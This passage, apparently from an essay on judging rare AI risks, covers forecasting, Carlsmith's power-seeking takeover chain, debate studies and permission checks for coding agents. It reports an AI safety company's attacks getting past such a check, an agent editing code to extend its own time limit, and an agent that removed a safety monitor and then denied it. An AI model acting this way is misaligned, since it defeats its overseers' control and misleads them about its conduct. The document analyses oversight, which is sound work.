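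AI forecasting bots probably make similar mistakes, partly because several of the leading ones read news from the same service. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI forecaster tied to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when nothing important has happened. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its point holds for any panel of bots that share a source. The developer of one successful bot combined several AI models and deliberately included one whose errors correlated only weakly with the others'.

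ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also shows a near tie between superforecasters and AI. On its scale, someone who always says 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9 and the best specialised AI's as 68.8. However, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but Harford notes that it admits this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

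None of these results tests judgment about rare disasters. Typical Metaculus questions in the spring were about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Even if all 99 questions had been about one-in-a-thousand events, there would have been too few, because it takes about 450 such questions to tell a forecaster who says 0.1% from one who says 1%.

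People and AI systems can also be wrong together. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous mathematics problems, that year. Averaging human and AI forecasts doesn't correct errors that both make in the same direction. An AI judge adds most to a panel when it errs on different questions than the people do.

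### Splitting a number into factors

Someone who can't estimate a quantity directly may be able to estimate its parts. Suppose a company wants to know how many damaging commands its users will approve next year. It could estimate and multiply the number of users, the number of commands per user, the share of commands that are dangerous, the share of dangerous commands that users approve, and the share of those approved commands that do damage.

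If the estimate of each factor is typically off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, five independent errors of ln 2 combine to √5 × ln 2, or 1.55, so the product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7. But if every factor is twice too high, the product is too high by

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Real biases may fall between these cases. If people guess towards the middle, they will tend to overestimate tiny shares and underestimate huge counts. If they doubled the three shares and halved the two counts, the answer would be only twice the true value.

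The calculation also suggests that splitting a question helps when a direct guess would be far off. A product that is off by a factor of 4.7 is worse than a direct guess that is typically off by a factor of two, but much better than one that is off by a factor of 100. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong found this pattern in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). In their reanalysis of two earlier studies, splitting improved accuracy for nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not for six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme, uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates of other quantities worse.

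Splitting the question is one of the few remedies that work best for extreme quantities. But the extreme quantities in these studies were mostly very large numbers that someone could look up, and the researchers had already worked out a suitable way to split each problem. People who estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster also have to work out how to split the question themselves.

### Branches nobody notices are missing

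Engineers often split a possible failure into a fault tree, a diagram whose branches show the ways it could happen. A tree can leave out some of those ways, and in *Fault Trees* (1978) Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people would notice. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a last branch for "all other problems", and asked what share of failures each branch accounted for.

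People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to the last branch, "all other problems". Others saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which the first group had said caused 39% of failures. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake, so knowing the subject well doesn't fully protect against it.

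Drawing more branches can cause the opposite error. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the chance that a random death had a natural cause at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. A company whose safety report lists twelve ways its model could cause a catastrophe may therefore report a higher total risk than one that groups them into three, even if both have the same evidence.

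Two teams that list possible failures separately can estimate roughly how many they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 20 ways for an agent to cause serious damage, another lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's items, so it probably found about half of all the failures, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. The estimate will be too low if some failures are hard for anyone to imagine, because both teams will miss them and the overlap will make the lists look more complete than they are. Aggregation and decomposition also fail in that case, because everyone misses the same things.

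### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to break the question of AI risk into steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first published in 2021. It covers one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and take power from people. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

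| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, act on their plans and understand their own situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause very great damage | 65% |
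| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

This approach spares people from judging a tiny probability directly and lets readers see which step they disagree about. But the product is still very sensitive to small changes in the figures. If every figure were ten percentage points higher (with the last one capped at 100%), the answer would be 13%, and if every figure were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%. Few people can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

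Critics say that long chains systematically make risks look too small. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised it in a review of Carlsmith's report. In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages that Trump had to survive, each with about even odds. Trump's win alone can't refute a 2% forecast, but a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone had thought, and so has a better than even chance at the sixth.

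The effect can be large. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is inherently hard to control. If it is, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The true chance of all six is

0.5 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>6</sup> ≈ 27%

Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities to avoid this mistake. The objection is that people don't adjust enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and that they are reluctant to give any step 98% when 80% sounds more modest. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, Carlsmith's figure excludes catastrophes that people cause with AI on purpose, so it is not an estimate of all AI risk.

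The objection has a limit, because people also make the opposite mistake. A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Splitting the story into steps shows how many things must happen for it to come true. A chain can lower an estimate that was too high or one that was already too low, depending on the case.

A useful check is to write a second chain for the outcome people hope for. Soares has argued that avoiding disaster requires many things to go well. If someone lists six things that all have to go right and gives each 65%, the chance of a good outcome is 7.5%. That person can't also accept Carlsmith's 5% for disaster unless other outcomes account for the remaining 87.5%. Comparing the chains shows how much the answer depends on which outcome the estimator chose to split up, though it doesn't show which answer is right.

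AI forecasters could help here, since a chain with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 branches, too many for a human panel. But each branch needs a conditional forecast, and Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to test such forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows. The same method could show whether long chains understate rare outcomes and by how much, at least inside the game.

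### Splitting up the work of oversight

Splitting a task can also help people judge AI work that is too long to check as a whole. Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries until one was left. People could compare each small summary with the text it covered without reading the whole book. The final summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of the books they were as good as human-written ones.

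Splitting the question is risky when the danger lies in how the parts fit together. Suppose an agent copies a customer database to a test folder, makes the folder accessible by a link, and later posts the link in a public discussion. Three reviewers who each see one step might all reasonably approve it. Someone still has to judge the combination, which brings back the original difficulty. Anthropic's users looked at plans much more critically than at single commands, and reviewing a plan gave them at least a chance to see such a combination.

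Another approach is to have an AI point out flaws to a person. Leike described an early test at OpenAI, in which people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and the company trained a critic model to find them. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did. But when people used its comments to judge other code, their accuracy rose by too little to rule out chance.

OpenAI also tried to make answers easier to check. One model learned to solve school maths problems correctly and convincingly, another learned to give wrong solutions that were just as convincing, and a small model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at spotting the wrong ones. When the company trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. These were easy problems with known answers, but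 the result suggests that developers can make an AI's work harder to supervise just by making it better at the task.

### Debate and the AI that is usually right

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. This is meant to help because a false claim should be harder to defend than to expose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were real. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

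Judges did worse when they heard only one AI, which the researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The more capable that AI was, the more often judges believed it and the less accurate they became.

In practice, an AI adviser usually gives the answer it thinks is right, and people know that answer is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple kinds of help in that situation and found no overall advantage. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In both experiments, the AI's initial answers were right 75% of the time, so a person could score 75% by accepting them all.

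In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to the AI and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the AI's. Half of them had first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to overall improvement, but those people were more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong. That comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning had no significant effect.

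In 72 cases, people reached the right answer even though the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI simply gave the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against an AI that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

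In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers had much more time, answering 48 questions each over several weeks with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the AI's answer and reasoning, and half also got a list of points to check, written by the same AI. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have looked mainly for evidence that the AI was right, though in specialist subjects they may also have been unable to recognise evidence that it was wrong.

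An earlier study by Sam Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more hopeful, because people working with an AI beat both unaided people and the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Part of the original success could be explained by people answering when they already knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the AI said. A pair that works this way will beat either one alone without anyone checking anything, but the advantage disappears once the AI knows everything the people know.

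The same pattern appears in a review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues describe. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI outperformed people. Jain and colleagues' combined system avoided this loss by sending people only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence, but that means nobody checks the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

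However, average accuracy may be the wrong test for dangerous work. Suppose an AI that approves or blocks commands makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, and each mistake does as much harm as 1,000 needless delays. A method of human review catches half of the mistakes but also wrongly overrules 2% of the correct decisions, causing a needless delay each time. Accuracy falls from 99.9% to 98%, but the expected harm per 1,000 decisions falls from the equivalent of 1,000 delays to about 520, because the review prevents half of the mistakes and adds only about 20 delays. If showing people both sides of a question does help them when the AI is wrong, it could be worth using even though it did not raise overall accuracy.

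## Setting rules in advance instead of judging case by case

Before an agent starts work, a company can also weigh harms against delays and decide which kinds of action to stop. The people who write the rule aren't in the middle of another task and can consult records and colleagues. One careful decision then covers thousands of prompts that users would otherwise judge in a few seconds each.

In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic favours clear rules over judgment when errors could do serious harm, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment could invite manipulation. All three conditions can apply to dangerous actions by AI agents. For example, a reviewer who decides case by case might accept an agent's persuasive explanation of why it needs to delete the backups.

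### When to stop an action

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing harm. Stopping it costs *C* if it was safe, mostly in delay, and letting it through costs *L* if it was harmful. It is better to stop the action when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, so *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 999 times *C*, the threshold is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. A reviewer who applied this rule to single commands would have to tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.2% chance, and people estimate such small chances poorly.

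Wrongly allowing an action can also cause a loss as large as *L*, while needlessly stopping one loses at most *C*. A reviewer who thinks the chance of harm is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should therefore stop the action, because the average is about 0.5%, five times the threshold.

To set a rule for a whole category of actions, a company needs to know only what share of them turn out to be harmful, which it can sometimes work out from its records. The table compares three policies for 1,000 actions of one kind when *L* is 999 times *C*. The reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, and refuses 3% of safe ones.

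| Share of actions that are harmful | Cost of stopping all | Cost of allowing all | Cost with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990*C* | 9,990*C* | 8,660*C* |
| 0.1% | 999*C* | 999*C* | 893*C* |
| 0.01% | 1,000*C* | 100*C* | 116*C* |

In the first row, a blanket ban prevents nearly nine-tenths of the cost that remains with the reviewer. A much better reviewer, who caught 90% of the harmful actions, would do about as well. In the last row, the ban is by far the worst policy, so a ban makes sense only for categories in which harm is common or severe enough.

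### Whether an action can be undone

Rules can avoid most of this estimation by using a feature that anyone can see, such as whether a deletion is permanent. Suppose an interruption takes a user one minute, restoring a file from the recycle bin takes four minutes, and replacing a permanently deleted file takes 999 minutes. Interrupting is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistaken deletion is above 20% for moving a file to the bin, or above 0.1% for deleting it permanently. A rule that allows moves to the bin and stops permanent deletions is right whenever that chance is between 0.1% and 20%, so whoever writes the rule needs only a rough idea of it.

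Reversibility can be harder to judge than this example suggests. An agent that posts a password on a public page can take it down, but someone may already have copied it. A file in the recycle bin is safe only if its owner notices it is gone before the bin is emptied. Several harmless-looking steps can also add up to an irreversible leak, as in the earlier example of the customer database.

Stopping an action can do harm too. If an agent detects an intruder copying files at night and proposes disconnecting the server, waiting for approval could do as much harm as a needless disconnection. If *C* equals *L*, the threshold rises to 50%, and a rule that always waits for a person would often be wrong.

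### Automated checks in use

The automated check in Anthropic's coding agent applies several rules of this kind. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic designed it never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and customers can add their own prohibitions. A user who still wants to take one of these prohibited actions has to turn the check off or run the command themselves.

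Other rules depend on facts that software can look up. The check receives a report on whether there are unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them. It also looks at whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the check is now on by default in new interactive sessions under every plan.

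Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automated check (2.4%), and there was a gap at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

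This comparison has other limits besides users choosing their own mode. The model that graded the sessions may have overlooked the same harms as the check. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of manual or automated sessions it flagged. If its systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would have appeared in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automated ones, making the automated rate higher instead of lower.

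The trial with professional testers avoids these problems, but its commands were clearly dangerous. In a pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that designed attacks to get past the check, the check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed most of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. This miss rate was far higher than in Anthropic's own figures, and they attribute the difference to the kind of task.

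### Who writes the rules

People can write bad rules for the same reasons they approve bad actions. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's coding agent had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed the agent to run any code in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. The agent's automated mode now ignores rules that broad.

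*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) directly compared rules with case-by-case approval. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond its instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

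One group decided on every action and blocked 60% of the seven. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI check referred to them, and blocked 54%. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They blocked only 40%, though the difference from the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

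The third group did badly mainly because its members decided so little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action beyond its instructions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. Their "allow" and "never" rules worked better, blocking 31 of the 46 such actions they applied to, or 67%. But people who chose "never" may already have been more cautious, and a "never" rule can also block something the user asked for.

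The AI check correctly referred all seven actions to the second group, who approved them 46% of the time. So even a check that finds every problem gives limited protection if the person making the final decision tends to approve.

The experiment is weaker evidence about catastrophes. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, and some people may have welcomed a lounge pass they hadn't asked for. A safety team writing a few rules about severe harms would probably think harder than people who set four rules in an 11-minute study. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group after random assignment had ended.

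Someone or something must also decide what a firm rule covers. Yan had an AI model sort software tools into categories from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

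### Cases nobody foresaw

Even well-written rules can fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent for scientific research built by Sakana AI. Its developers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The developers could have prevented this by enforcing the limit with software that the agent had no permission to change, but only if they had foreseen the problem.

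OpenAI has tried to combine rules with judgment in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) compared the Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case. The Spec had a small set of hard rules that users could not override and a larger set of defaults that they could. For unclear cases, it listed considerations to balance, such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping side effects in proportion to the task.

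OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version keeps firm safety boundaries, drops most of the detailed style rules and expands the guidance on side effects.

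Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI kept the same red lines but moved the section on controlling side effects from the level that nobody outside OpenAI can override to one that users can. This may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise many side effects. But protection against irreversible side effects now depends partly on users not switching it off, and most users of Anthropic's coding agent had switched off at least some of its permission prompts.

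Giving the model more discretion doesn't remove human error either, because a model trained on human ratings can learn the raters' insensitivity to scale. The new Spec also leaves some of the hardest decisions with the user. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not act on its prediction of what the user would decide after more thought.

A written boundary also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Developers therefore need separate software that blocks the most dangerous actions even if the model attempts them.

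### What overseers forget

If software handles the routine decisions, people get less practice for the difficult ones. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. Passi and Singh argue that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

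It is still unclear how much skill people lose by working with AI agents. A position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on decades of research into older kinds of automation, but its evidence on AI comes partly from early studies and personal accounts. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorted a large collection of scenarios about workplace agents and found that 17% described workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. This percentage doesn't measure how often real workers stop checking.

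Keeping every approval prompt might not preserve skill, because someone who approves commands without reading them gets no useful practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that constant approvals wear down a reviewer's attention. They also warn of a loop in which developers train agents on careless approvals and the agents learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim.

Their remedies include fixed limits on what an agent may do without approval, so the objection about skill is compatible with setting rules in advance. They also want actions to be approved by someone who does not benefit from them. They would add regular work without AI, planted errors, breaks and rotation between tasks. A company could let software handle routine commands and spend some of the time saved on these measures.

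European law also requires these skills. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it. Because these requirements concern what overseers are able to do, they don't oblige a person to approve every action. A company could therefore use automated checks for routine decisions and still comply, provided its overseers can recognise a failure and stop it.

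Overseers need more than a stop button to intervene effectively. Passi and Singh argue that they must know the system's limits, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies could test overseers by planting failures and measuring how many they stop in time. Without such tests, overseers risk becoming what Passi and Singh call "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.
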